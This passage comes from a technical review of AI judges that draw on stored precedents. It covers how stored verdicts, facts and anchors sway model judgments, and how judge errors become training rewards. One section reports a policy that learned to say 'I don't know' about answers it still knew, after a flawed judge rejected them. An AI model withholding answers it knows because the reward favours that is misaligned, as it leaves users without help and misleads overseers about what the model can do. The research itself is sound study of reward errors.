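The decision-makers always selected from 15 cases. Chen and Zhang simulated retrieval windows of $k$ = 1, 3, 5 and 10 by ignoring any selected precedent outside the first $k$ results. They compared accuracy with two reference lines. The *oracle* line is correct whenever at least one retrieved case has the correct verdict, which is the highest accuracy that selection could achieve. The *nearest-neighbor* line treats every retrieved case as a precedent to measure how well the vote works without selection.

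Even the oracle made mistakes at small values of $k$, because sometimes no retrieved case had the correct verdict, but it came closer to perfect accuracy as $k$ grew. The accuracy of case law grounding didn't rise consistently with $k$, and it never differed significantly between neighboring values. It leveled off at about $k = 3$ for the toxicity group that had seen toxic content but not been targeted by it, and at about $k = 5$ for r/Coronavirus, while r/Games was still improving at $k = 10$. In r/AmItheAsshole it rose and then fell, and even the best value of $k$ was not significantly better than the rules (p = 0.079). Chen and Zhang advise against very small values of $k$ because accuracy was erratic at $k = 1$ and $k = 3$.

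The oracle is a generous standard when there are only two possible verdicts. If each retrieved case independently has a 70% chance of having the correct verdict, the chance that at least one of $k$ cases has it is $1 - 0.3^k$, which is 70% for one case, 97.3% for three and 99.8% for five. A high oracle line may therefore mean only that both verdicts are among the results, which doesn't help the selector choose between them.

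The nearest-neighbor line is a more useful comparison because any improvement over it comes from selection. However, the significance tests compared case law grounding with written rules, not with this line. The gains in the table therefore combine the effects of retrieval and selection, and a simple vote among the retrieved cases might achieve much of the improvement without 15 model calls.

The simulation works for a model that assesses each case separately, since removing the tenth case can't change how it assesses the first. It doesn't work for a judge that reads all the cases in one prompt, because an extra case can change how the judge interprets the others. Developers of such a judge have to test each window size directly.

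### Setting a precedent aside

In the forgiveness example, a careful selector would drop the truthful letter in case A. It would also set aside case C because of the inheritance motive, unless the recorded reason for rejecting that case also applies to the target.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* formally defines this reasoning, building on CATO, which distinguishes precedents by factors that are missing or new. When a factor that supported the old verdict is missing from the new case, the distinction is *significant* if nothing else in the new case effectively supports any of the broader reasons behind that factor.

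The speaker's gain distinguishes case C from the target, but whether that distinction is significant depends on how the maintainers grouped the factors. If they grouped the gain under the broader reason that the lie exploits the father, nothing else in the target supports that reason, so the distinction is significant and the selector can set case C aside. If they grouped it under the broader reason that the lie abuses the father's trust, the invented words in the target also support that reason, so the distinction is not significant and the selector keeps case C.

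The study tested six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 253 artificial pairs of trade-secret cases per task. Each case was a list of four factors. The models were good at listing the distinctions. Their accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 92.1% when they had to say whether a lawyer could emphasize or downplay one distinction, but fell to between 11.5% and 34.0% when they had to find all the significant distinctions in a pair.

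The last task was strict, since a model that found two of three significant distinctions scored zero, and newer models may do much better. Still, the results suggest asking a selector to list the differences and then assess them one at a time, rather than give a single overall answer. The models used more reasoning tokens when they were wrong than when they were right, so longer reasoning was not a sign of a better answer.

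### Thresholds, conflicts and empty selections

Filtering by a minimum similarity score takes less computation, and the moderation system CaseLaw sets such a threshold for each stored case. In the running example, a threshold of 0.70 on text similarity would keep cases C and A, which a careful selector rejects, and remove case B, the only one it might use. A threshold of 0.40 on factor overlap would remove case A instead. No threshold on either measure can remove case C without also removing the others, because C ranks first on both. A threshold can screen out remote cases, but detecting a close case with the wrong motive requires a separate check.

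Precedents that pass the filter may still conflict. Taking the most common verdict is simple but discards information. For toxicity ratings of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the most common value is 1, although the average is 2.8. With moral verdicts, this method also ignores how the votes split. Suppose cases B and C both pass the filter, and people approved case B by 7 to 3 but rejected case C by 6 to 4. The verdicts are tied, so the program follows the closer precedent, case C, and rejects the message. But the average share of votes for approval is (0.7 + 0.4)/2, or 0.55, which slightly favors approval. When a small change in the formula reverses the verdict, the system should treat the precedents as inconclusive.

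Sometimes no retrieved case applies. For example, the selector might dismiss case B as well, because the father's mind is clear and the woman has dementia. Case law grounding then treats all the retrieved cases as tied at zero votes and uses the verdict of the nearest one. The program would reject the forgiveness message on the basis of case C, which the selector had just dismissed. This fallback may be tolerable for routine moderation, where similar cases often share a verdict, but it would defeat the purpose of selection in a moral case bank.

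A better option is for the judge to fall back on the written principles, but it then faces the same conflict between honesty and kindness that precedents were supposed to help with. The record should at least show that no precedent supported the label. The judge could also abstain, which avoids an arbitrary label but gives the policy no feedback on the requests that the bank covers least well.

Sending the case to people is slower, but it adds the missing precedent to the bank. If 5% of 10,000 targets had no applicable case, panels of ten would have to cast 5,000 votes. Grouping similar targets and asking about one from each group would require fewer votes, though the selector would still have to check whether each verdict applies to the rest of its group.

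### Binding and advisory precedents

In case law grounding, the decision-maker must adopt the most common verdict among the selected precedents. This is looser than the a fortiori rule, under which a precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong as the precedent. To test whether binding mattered, Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants for their own final decision, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had selected.

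In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than rule-based decisions (p-values from 0.266 to 0.635). The pattern reversed in the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than rule-based ones (p = 0.020) and binding precedents showed no significant gain.

The same people saw the same cases under both conditions, so in the four groups they may have lost accuracy when they departed from their chosen precedents. But Chen and Zhang only tested each condition against the rules, not against the other condition. In samples this small, one result can be significant and another not, even if the underlying accuracies are similar. The r/AmItheAsshole result also suggests that binding may work less well when cases contain complicated personal details.

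Chen and Zhang didn't run this comparison with GPT-4 Turbo because they couldn't fit all the precedents into one prompt. The model's gains therefore come from a system in which it selected cases and a program determined the verdict. A judge that reads all the cases in one prompt and then decides is more like the people who made free decisions. The study doesn't show whether such a judge would achieve the same gains, since a language model may follow precedents more or less closely than people do. Current models can easily read 15 short cases at once, so researchers could now run the comparison.

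Some evidence from law suggests that models follow precedent more strictly than human judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities. One version of the precedent required proof that such support was specifically directed at the crimes, and the other did not. The materials also portrayed the defendant as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The judges tended to discount the precedent and favor the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and disregarded sympathy, as law students had done, and other models mostly did the same.

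That precedent was straightforward to follow because it settled a point of law, whereas Cases B and C offer only verdicts on partly similar facts. Sympathy can also matter morally where it doesn't matter legally. The father's fear and grief are among the reasons for sending the message, so a judge that ignored them to follow a precedent would leave out part of the case.

Calling a precedent advisory doesn't guarantee that the judge will treat it that way. Yao and colleagues found that telling one model not to rely on recorded decisions reduced their influence without removing it. Developers who want a judgment independent of the stored verdicts may have to hide those verdicts from the judge.

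Binding an AI judge to precedent is hardest to justify when the stored verdicts are disputed. Case law grounding relies on past decisions being reliable. This was reasonable in its tests, where the precedents and the correct answers came from the same forum's moderators or the same group of raters. Precedents helped decision-makers reproduce a group's practice, including standards missing from its written rules. A moral case bank can also be used to reproduce voters' judgments, but those judgments may still be wrong.

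The dementia case, which drew three dissenting votes, shows why it is hard to decide how far a precedent should bind. If the case binds, the judge must fully approve every later lie that the selector considers similar, and the dissenters' objection has no effect. If it is advisory, the judge can give the objection more weight when the listener's mind is clear, but two judges may reach different verdicts. Precedents also may not make judgments more consistent. In Chen and Zhang's study, they increased agreement among participants about moderation, but not about toxicity.

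One compromise is to make a precedent binding only if a large panel largely agreed, the recorded reasons cover the new case, and the selector finds no significant distinction. A precedent in which 48 of 50 people approved of a lie could then bind the judge, while the dementia case would remain advisory. For the forgiveness message, the judge would see case B with its vote split and both sides' reasons, and would have to state whether the father's clear mind changes the verdict. A judge that considers a binding precedent mistaken can still apply it and flag it for a new vote, as a lower court can follow a ruling while criticizing it.

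## How the cases shown change the judge's verdict

If the judge reads the dementia case before labeling the forgiveness message, both the stored verdict and the facts of that case can influence it. The verdict records that people approved the carer's lie, which presumably pushes the judge toward approval. The judge may also compare facts such as the woman's failing memory with the father's clear mind. That comparison could push it either way, depending on whether it brings out what the two lies share or what the father's case lacks. Adding or removing the whole case can't separate these influences. In November 2026, Yao and colleagues separated them by changing one part of a precedent at a time.

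### Stored verdicts and facts, changed separately

The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty, as short lists of numbered criteria. From 310 requests, they kept the 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one to three of four trial decisions made without precedents. A precedent has the most room to change the outcome in close cases like these.

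For each target, they wrote near-copies with a few details changed. In three *approve-side* cases, the new details made approval the right answer under the policy, and in three *deny-side* cases, they made denial right. The model then saw the policy, the target and the three cases from one side. Those cases were all marked "approve", all marked "deny" or shown without verdicts.

In one target case, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment runs out after about ten minutes of showering. Airbnb's policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. In one deny-side case, the shower head sprays slightly to one side. In one approve-side case, there is no hot water in winter and the guest leaves on the second day. DeepSeek decided the request six times under each condition.

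| Precedents shown | Approvals out of 6 |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Deny-side cases marked "deny" | 0 |
| The same cases marked "approve" | 6 |
| Deny-side cases without verdicts | 6 |
| Approve-side cases without verdicts | 0 |

Changing only the stored verdicts raised the request's approvals from zero to six. When the cases were shown without verdicts, worse problems in those cases made the problem in the request seem less serious. DeepSeek called ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience when it saw cases of guests who had no hot water or no water at all, but called it an amenity that didn't function when it saw the case of the crooked shower head.

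The averages over all 65 targets follow the same pattern. The table shows DeepSeek's approval rate in percent. Without precedents, it was 51.5%.

| Precedents shown | Marked "approve" | Without verdicts | Marked "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three approve-side cases | 40.0 | 34.6 | 6.4 |
| Three deny-side cases | 76.7 | 58.5 | 32.1 |

The *label effect* is the change in approval when the same precedents carry "approve" instead of "deny", averaged over the two sets of facts:

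$$L = \frac{(40.0 - 6.4) + (76.7 - 32.1)}{2} = 39.1 \text{ points}$$

The *facts contrast* is the change when approve-side cases replace deny-side ones, with no verdicts shown in either set. Here it is about −24 points, from 58.5% to 34.6%.

Wrong precedents moved DeepSeek's verdicts much further than correct ones did. When every stored verdict is right, the two influences nearly cancel. DeepSeek's approval rate was 40.0% with three correctly approved cases and 32.1% with three correctly denied ones, a gap of 8 points. When every stored verdict is wrong, the influences add up. The rate was 76.7% with deny-side cases marked "approve" and 6.4% with approve-side cases marked "deny", a gap of 70 points. Even three correct approvals left the rate below the 51.5% DeepSeek reached with no precedents.

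### Differences between models

Yao and colleagues repeated the test with three Claude and three GPT models. They also wrote a second set of near-copies, changing only the details relevant to the disputed criterion. The table shows both results for each model in percentage points, with the second set after the slash.

| Model | Label effect | Facts contrast |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 / +51.9 | −23.8 / −12.1 |
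| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 / +31.3 | −22.1 / −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 / +23.1 | −27.2 / −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 / −3.6 | −19.0 / −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 / +36.4 | −19.5 / −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 / +2.3 | −12.8 / −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 / −7.9 | −27.2 / −41.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the stored verdicts. Opus and Sol, the largest models in their families, showed no positive label effect, and with the second set Sol moved away from the stored verdicts. An average near zero can also result from opposite shifts on different requests. With the second set, "approve" verdicts raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20.

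The facts contrast was negative in all six Claude and GPT models with both sets of cases, so hiding the stored verdicts from the judge would not make the precedents neutral.

Added instructions reduced DeepSeek's label effect but did not eliminate it. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points without any added instruction, 21.8 points with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide, and 29.1 points with an instruction not to rely on past decisions. The last two estimates are too uncertain to show which wording works better. Letting the model reason before answering also reduced the effect, from 55.1 to 37.5 points in a test with fictional policies.

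### Why the facts push the other way

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the facts contrast. The first is *discriminative inference*, in which the model uses the approve-side cases to work out which fact the target lacks, whether or not the policy makes that fact decisive. The second is a *contrast bias*, in which strong cases raise the standard the model applies, so an ordinary request looks worse than it would alone.

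The second explanation has a precedent in web search. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had older models score batches of documents for relevance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same documents lower scores after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones, but the pattern slightly reversed for LLaMa2-70B in the longest batches.

DeepSeek's facts contrast was nearly the same on requests that people would deny (−25.0 points) as on requests that people would approve (−24.6). If DeepSeek were detecting shortcomings that justify denial, the contrast would likely be larger on the first group. The similarity doesn't rule out discriminative inference, because a model can also react to missing facts that the policy treats as irrelevant.

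Under either explanation, a judge that doesn't follow stored verdicts might give the forgiveness message the opposite verdict to the precedent it reads. The message looks dishonest next to case A, the truthful farewell letter, which was approved, and kind next to case C, the lie told to change a will, which was rejected.

Such a shift can be justified. A lawyer who distinguishes a precedent also reasons from what the new case lacks, and the will is a good reason to treat the two lies differently. But the difference has to be relevant to the verdict. Under the a fortiori rule, approving a stronger case implies nothing about a weaker one, so approving three clear cases is no reason to deny a borderline one.

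### Copying the nearest verdict

Stored verdicts influenced the judge mostly when the precedents were near-copies of the target. When Yao and colleagues instead gave DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which they could not distinguish from zero. The facts contrast shrank less, from −30.3 to −16.7.

*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) reported an early version of this finding, the *copying effect*, in two open models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The models classified customer reviews as positive or negative, and one of the labeled examples in the prompt was identical to the review they had to classify. They repeated that example's label 91% and 94% of the time when it was correct, and 74% and 82% of the time when it was wrong. With randomly chosen examples, incorrect labels did little harm. Retrieval looks for the most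 similar cases, which are the ones where a wrong label does the most damage.

When the retrieved examples are labeled correctly, a model that merely copies their labels can appear to have good judgment. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had older open models sort political texts into categories. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, adding 20 retrieved examples to the written definitions raised Mistral-7B's F1 score from 0.548 to 0.774. A simple vote among the same examples, with no language model, achieved 93% of that gain. The language model added the most when the examples had conflicting labels.

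Including the written definitions did little to offset wrong examples. After the researchers switched category labels on the retrieved reports, Mistral scored 0.407 with the examples alone and 0.455 with the correct definitions beside them. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.402 and 0.430. If a current judge behaved the same way, including principles about honesty and kindness in the prompt would do little to offset a mistaken precedent there.

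Showing a case with the wrong verdict can also do more harm than leaving it out. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. For 1,057 texts that each came with three correctly labeled examples, Bodner either deleted examples or gave them wrong labels. Wrong labels lowered accuracy by 13.1 points more than deletion did. When the wrong labels all named the same category, accuracy was another 13.2 points lower than when they named different ones. Errors can't be spread across categories this way in a bank with only two verdicts, because every wrong approval supports the same answer.

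When each of the easier texts was shown with three examples, one wrongly labelled example lowered Jev's accuracy by 2.9 points, two by 11.4 and three by 38.2. A judge that behaved like this could often still label a response correctly after seeing one mistaken precedent, but not after seeing three copies of it. Bodner recommends dropping an example if its label is doubtful. In a bank of moral cases, that advice suits labels that may have been recorded wrongly better than cases where the vote was split.

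### Do precedents ground the judge?

In the experiments so far, Yao and colleagues chose the precedents themselves. They also built a store of all 780 near-copies with correct verdicts and used a BM25 keyword search to pick three for each target. Marking all three "approve" instead of "deny" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 71.0 points.

They then flipped every verdict in the store, which moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points toward the wrong verdicts. This shift may be smaller because a search can return both approvals and denials, so flipping the verdicts might only reverse a 2 to 1 majority. The shift was still 15.6 points after they removed the target's near-copies from the store. Opus and Sol showed no detectable shift toward the flipped verdicts.

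Despite that resistance, the retrieved cases did not help the larger models. Three people who hadn't written the requests judged 40 of them from the policy alone and reached a clear answer on 39. Correctly labeled precedents lowered Opus's agreement with those answers by 19.7 points and Sol's by 15.4, compared with no precedents. Flipping the precedents' verdicts then raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points but lowered DeepSeek's by 23.9.

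These results complicate the claim that precedents ground a judge. Caputo's argument for precedents depends on the judge learning from each case what its deciders meant. DeepSeek followed the recorded verdict even when it contradicted the facts and the policy. Opus and Sol ignored wrong verdicts, but the correctly decided cases still moved their own verdicts away from people's answers.

The drop of 15 to 20 points is hard to explain as the judge learning something from the precedents that the annotators missed. The precedents were clear cases, and the annotators agreed with the recorded side in all 70 that they checked. Clear cases on either side of a boundary give little information about where it lies. The human answers may still be a weak standard, because the policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40 requests and the annotators judged them without seeing any precedents.

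Precedents can help more when they contain information that the written rules leave out. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) gave Jev the names and descriptions of Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies and asked which one, if any, a sentence broke. Adding the five most similar past decisions raised its accuracy from 29.4% to 51.6%, probably because they showed how annotators separated overlapping policies.

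Precedents made another model, Laya, worse at identifying tweets that annotators had marked as offensive. The researchers measured how often a model scores a random offensive tweet above a random inoffensive one, where 0.5 is chance. With precedents, Jev improved from 0.789 to 0.816, but Laya fell from 0.800 to 0.702 and flagged many more tweets as offensive. On a second dataset, Laya fell from 0.604 to 0.515, barely above chance.

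The best label effect for a moral judge is above zero. In the refund study, the written policy was the authority, so a judge that followed a verdict against the policy made a mistake. In a bank of moral cases, people's votes may be the best available evidence about a question that the principles leave open. A judge with no label effect would ignore the sound verdicts in such a bank along with the mistaken ones.

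### When most of the retrieved cases were approved

The mix of verdicts in the stored cases can make a judge more lenient, even if every verdict is correct. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested a small judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, that checked answers to questions about videos against reference answers. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. Two people labeled the same 200 answers, and another AI model settled their disagreements. In the final labels, 56.5% of the answers were accepted.

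| Accepting examples out of four | Judge's acceptance rate | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

With three accepting examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 of the 87 answers that the consensus rejected (76%). With one accepting example, it wrongly accepted 38%. Skewing the examples toward rejection did not produce a matching shift in verdicts, since the judge's overall acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate. On a second dataset, the judge accepted 83.0% of answers with three accepting examples and again stayed close to the human rate, 63.5%, with one.

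Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward acceptance, so accepting examples pushed it further, while rejecting examples first had to overcome that lean. They did not record the judge's probabilities, which would have allowed a direct test of this explanation. The result also depends on a single set of mostly accepting examples, which covered a different mix of question types from the other sets.

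The direction of the bias may vary between judges, so a developer would have to measure it for each one. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, adding "deny" verdicts to unlabeled cases lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 26 to 28 points, while adding "approve" verdicts raised it by only 5 to 18.

Suppose the bank contains many approved comforting lies and few rejected ones. A search for the forgiveness message might return three approvals and one rejection. If the judge reacted like LLaMA-3.1-8B, it would become more likely to approve the next response, even if only the rejected case was relevant.

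One remedy is to balance the examples, as Ahmad and colleagues recommend. Class-RAG does something similar by retrieving two safe and two unsafe prompts each time. But the proportion of approvals among similar cases is itself evidence, and balancing hides it. If people approved nine of the ten most similar cases, the judge would still see five approvals and five rejections. Mishra and colleagues found that choosing the nearest examples overall usually worked better than choosing some from every category. On the violence reports, Mistral scored 0.774 with the nearest examples and 0.719 with examples from each category.

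Developers could keep the natural balance of verdicts among the neighbors and check its effect by comparing the judge's approval rate with people's votes, separately for targets whose neighbors were mostly approved and targets whose neighbors were mostly rejected. If the judge is too lenient only in the first group, that balance is probably part of the cause.

The choice of examples also matters, apart from their balance. When Ahmad and colleagues used a single example, the acceptance rate ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five random draws. Some of that spread came from the model answering the questions, which saw the same examples. With four examples, the range was only about 4 points, excluding the accept-heavy set. Retrieval in effect draws new examples for every target, so if it retrieves very few, the judge could be more lenient with one reply than with a similar one.

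### Earlier judgments in the prompt

A prompt may also contain an earlier judgment of the same response, for example if the system stores the judge's own labels or sends a revised draft back with its old score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information acts as an anchor, a starting value that pulls later estimates toward it. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and listed an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from scores below the pass mark of 4.

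Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The prompt also mentioned the attempt number, so the earlier score may not account for the whole drop.

Anchoring affected category labels too. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance categories and got 167 of 219 right when it saw no earlier label. When the researchers added a wrong label, the model switched to it in 17 of those 167 cases (10.18%). Warning the model to ignore earlier judgments prevented the average loss of accuracy in sorting messages, but did not reduce anchoring in the scores it gave a summary. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the summary's score drop further. Leaving the earlier judgment out of the prompt is safer than relying on a warning.

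A judge's earlier verdicts can have a similar effect if it labels many responses in one conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) compared 12 models' verdicts on items shown alone with their verdicts after earlier questions and answers. The most common verdict changed in 15.3% of comparisons. The effect was about twice as large on items that a model was unsure about, and five earlier turns had as much influence as fifty. A judge labeling eight replies to the forgiveness request should therefore see each one in a new conversation, or its verdict on the first reply may influence its verdicts on the other seven.

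### From refund requests to moral dilemmas

Yao and colleagues studied refunds, warranties and insurance claims, not moral dilemmas. They chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek and wrote the near-copies themselves, so the size of the effects could differ with real requests. A moral judge may also rely more on precedents, because a rule like "be kind" gives it less guidance than a refund policy with criteria such as a reporting deadline. But firm training can make a judge less likely to follow precedents, as it did when Class-RAG kept most of its verdicts on unsafe prompts after researchers flipped the labels in its library.

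Some evidence suggests that models' moral judgments also shift with context. When Sauter and Schirmer changed the details of a dilemma, most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option. But they changed the dilemma being judged, and a morally relevant detail there should sometimes change the answer. The experiment doesn't show how a model would react to the same details in a neighboring case.

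People may share the contrast bias. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that human moral judgments shift with the order of the scenarios, and that it is still unclear whether such effects are larger in language models. The votes in a moral case bank could therefore have the same bias. Someone who votes on the forgiveness message right after reading about the lie told to change a will may judge the message more kindly than someone who has just read the truthful letter. Maintainers can reduce this problem by showing each voter the cases in a different random order.

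Developers can run the same test on a moral judge. They would first collect responses that the judge approves between 25% and 75% of the time without precedents. For the forgiveness message, a near-copy on the approve side could say that the son has forgiven his father and asked the user to tell him. Case C would be a near-copy on the deny side. The judge would see each kind of case with an approving verdict, a rejecting verdict and no verdict. Developers would then repeat the test with the real retriever, and again whenever they change the judge, because even models from the same family reacted differently.

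## How retrieval errors reach the reward signal

A judge's mistakes can do more damage in training than in a single decision, because the policy writes thousands of responses and shifts toward those the judge approves. The policy can therefore learn any mistake the judge keeps making. A judge that consults precedents is prone to repeating mistakes because it retrieves the same cases for similar targets.

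Suppose a panel would reject the forgiveness message, which is a lie, and approve a truthful one. Four kinds of retrieval error could lead the judge to approve the lie.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| The search misses a relevant case | People rejected a nurse's false report that a patient's estranged wife sends her love. That case shares few words with the target, so the search returns the approved dementia case instead |
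| The search fetches a misleading case | The search returns the truthful farewell letter, and the judge copies its approval |
| The stored verdict is wrong | The search returns the nurse's case, but the bank lists it as approved |
| The neighborhood is one-sided | The search returns four approved comforting lies and no rejected ones. Every stored verdict is correct, but the mix makes the judge more lenient |

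The same errors can lead the judge to reject the truthful message. A message that offers the father affection but no forgiveness may look cold next to a comforting lie marked "approved". A single bad precedent can therefore cause both false accepts and false rejects on the same request.

A missed case affects only the targets whose wording hides the match, while a wrong stored verdict can affect every similar target for which it is retrieved. The damage also depends on the judge, since flipped verdicts swayed DeepSeek but not the two largest models that Yao and colleagues tested with retrieval.

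### From error rates to rewards

Let the true reward $r$ be 1 for a response that deserves approval and 0 for one that doesn't. The false-accept rate $a$ is how often the judge approves a response with $r = 0$, and the false-reject rate $b$ is how often it rejects one with $r = 1$. If approval earns 1 and rejection earns 0, a bad response earns $a$ on average and a good one earns $1 - b$. One formula covers both:

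$$E[\text{reward} \mid r] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r$$

Gupta and Joshi (2026) use this formula in *Checking the Checkers*, their review of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards. The first term is the same for every response, so it cancels when training compares each response with its group's average. This leaves the signal, $1 - a - b$, the average gap in reward between a good response and a bad one. Statisticians call it Youden's index.

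With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, bad responses earn 0.1 and good ones 0.8, a gap of 0.7. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.45$, they earn 0.5 and 0.55, and chance differences within a group of eight will usually be larger than the gap. When $a + b = 1$, the judge approves good and bad responses equally often, for example 90% of both, and the reward gives no training signal. When $a + b$ exceeds 1, bad responses earn more than good ones, and training makes them more common.

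Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how quickly this happens when training normalizes rewards within each group. If $p$ is the policy's chance of giving a bad response to a prompt, it changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{1 - a - b}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1 - p)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each training step and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of $1 - a - b$ determines the direction. If it is positive, bad responses eventually disappear, and if it is negative, they take over. Its size affects only the speed, so a signal of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when the signal was positive and fell when it was negative.

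Slower learning can still mean a worse model, because developers stop training at some point. Gupta and Joshi report that the coding model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With a signal of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts. False accepts did slightly more damage here, although the formula treats the two kinds of error as equally harmful.

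### When good average accuracy hides a reversed reward

The formula assumes the same error rates for every request. Retrieval makes that unlikely, because a bad precedent affects only the requests similar to it. For example, the judge could be reliable on most requests but make many mistakes on the 10% that depend on one bad precedent.

| Requests | Share | $a$ | $b$ | Accuracy | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
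| Most requests | 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Region served by the bad precedent | 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% | −0.2 |
| All requests together | 100% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 85% | 0.7 |

The judge's overall accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.85$. A second judge whose errors were spread evenly, with $a = b = 0.15$ everywhere, would have the same overall accuracy and error rates. Its signal would be 0.7 on every request, which equals the first judge's average. But the first judge trains the policy in the wrong direction on a tenth of the requests.

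Suppose the forgiveness request falls in that region, and the policy writes six lies and two truthful replies. The lies receive an average reward of 0.6 and the truthful replies 0.4, so the group average is 0.55, and training makes the lies more likely. By Rad and colleagues' equation, the policy worsens fastest when half its replies are bad, nearly eight times as fast as when 90% already are. Moral dilemmas may often produce such an even split.

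A reward model can learn the same reversal from the judge's comparisons. It is not given the precedents, so it can reproduce the error only if something in the text, such as a mention of a dying listener, identifies the affected requests.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with designed error patterns. Even on a relatively simple task, some patterns slowed learning, some halted it early and some made performance collapse. The overall error rate and Youden's index poorly predicted which would happen.

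### What policies learn from concentrated errors

Reversing the reward on some requests doesn't always ruin training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of a model's math questions. Its accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. The researchers had scattered the reversals across the questions, so the model could not find a rule for when to answer wrongly. But requests near a bad precedent share features, and the policy may learn to answer wrongly when those features appear.

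*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested something close to this with short factual questions. In 814 training runs, models with seven to eight billion parameters either answered or said "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always received 0.5.

One AI judge was too strict when grading answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B answered twelve such questions correctly among its 750 training questions, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama responded "I don't know" to 98% of unseen questions about former-state capitals that it could name before training. It still answered questions about present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named the right former-state capital 94%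 of the time, so training had not erased the knowledge.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else. With a grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, rejecting all twelve instead of none raised Llama's refusals on unseen former-state capitals from 5% to 90%. With a stricter grader, rejecting just four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

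The usual statistics did not reveal the problem. Per 100 new questions, models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, and models trained with random rejections at the same rate refused 26.6. Compared with random rejections, the judges changed which questions the models refused but hardly changed how many. A majority vote of five judges didn't help either, because the judges had the same doubts.

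Mistakes about individual answers spread much less. When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy memorized it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. This suggests that a bad precedent does the most harm when the policy can recognize the requests that the precedent affects. Yue and Vance did not establish this for open-ended responses. Their test on a task about refusing requests was inconclusive because the judges' rejections did not cluster by category.

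Under their reward, a policy can also give up on good answers before the signal reverses. Because eleven of twelve right answers to those training questions were rejected, a right answer earned about 0.08 on average, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Milder errors can have the same effect. If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, good responses still earn more than bad ones (0.4 against 0.1), but a reply that reliably earns 0.5 beats both. A moral judge with these error rates could therefore train the policy to give vague sympathy instead of advice if it approved vague replies more than 40% of the time.

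### How much noise training tolerates

Some earlier studies concluded that training tolerates large numbers of wrong labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that about 16% of the math answers labeled "incorrect" in the data behind one such conclusion were correct. They removed these and trained a model only on wrong answers. Its accuracy was 8–10% lower than after training on correct ones. When half the answers were wrong, five algorithms that other researchers had proposed as improvements did about as well as the standard one, and all fell more than 3% short of training on clean data.

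Zhu and Kang also studied human errors. They checked 600 examples that paired questions with database queries and corrected errors in 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5–12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

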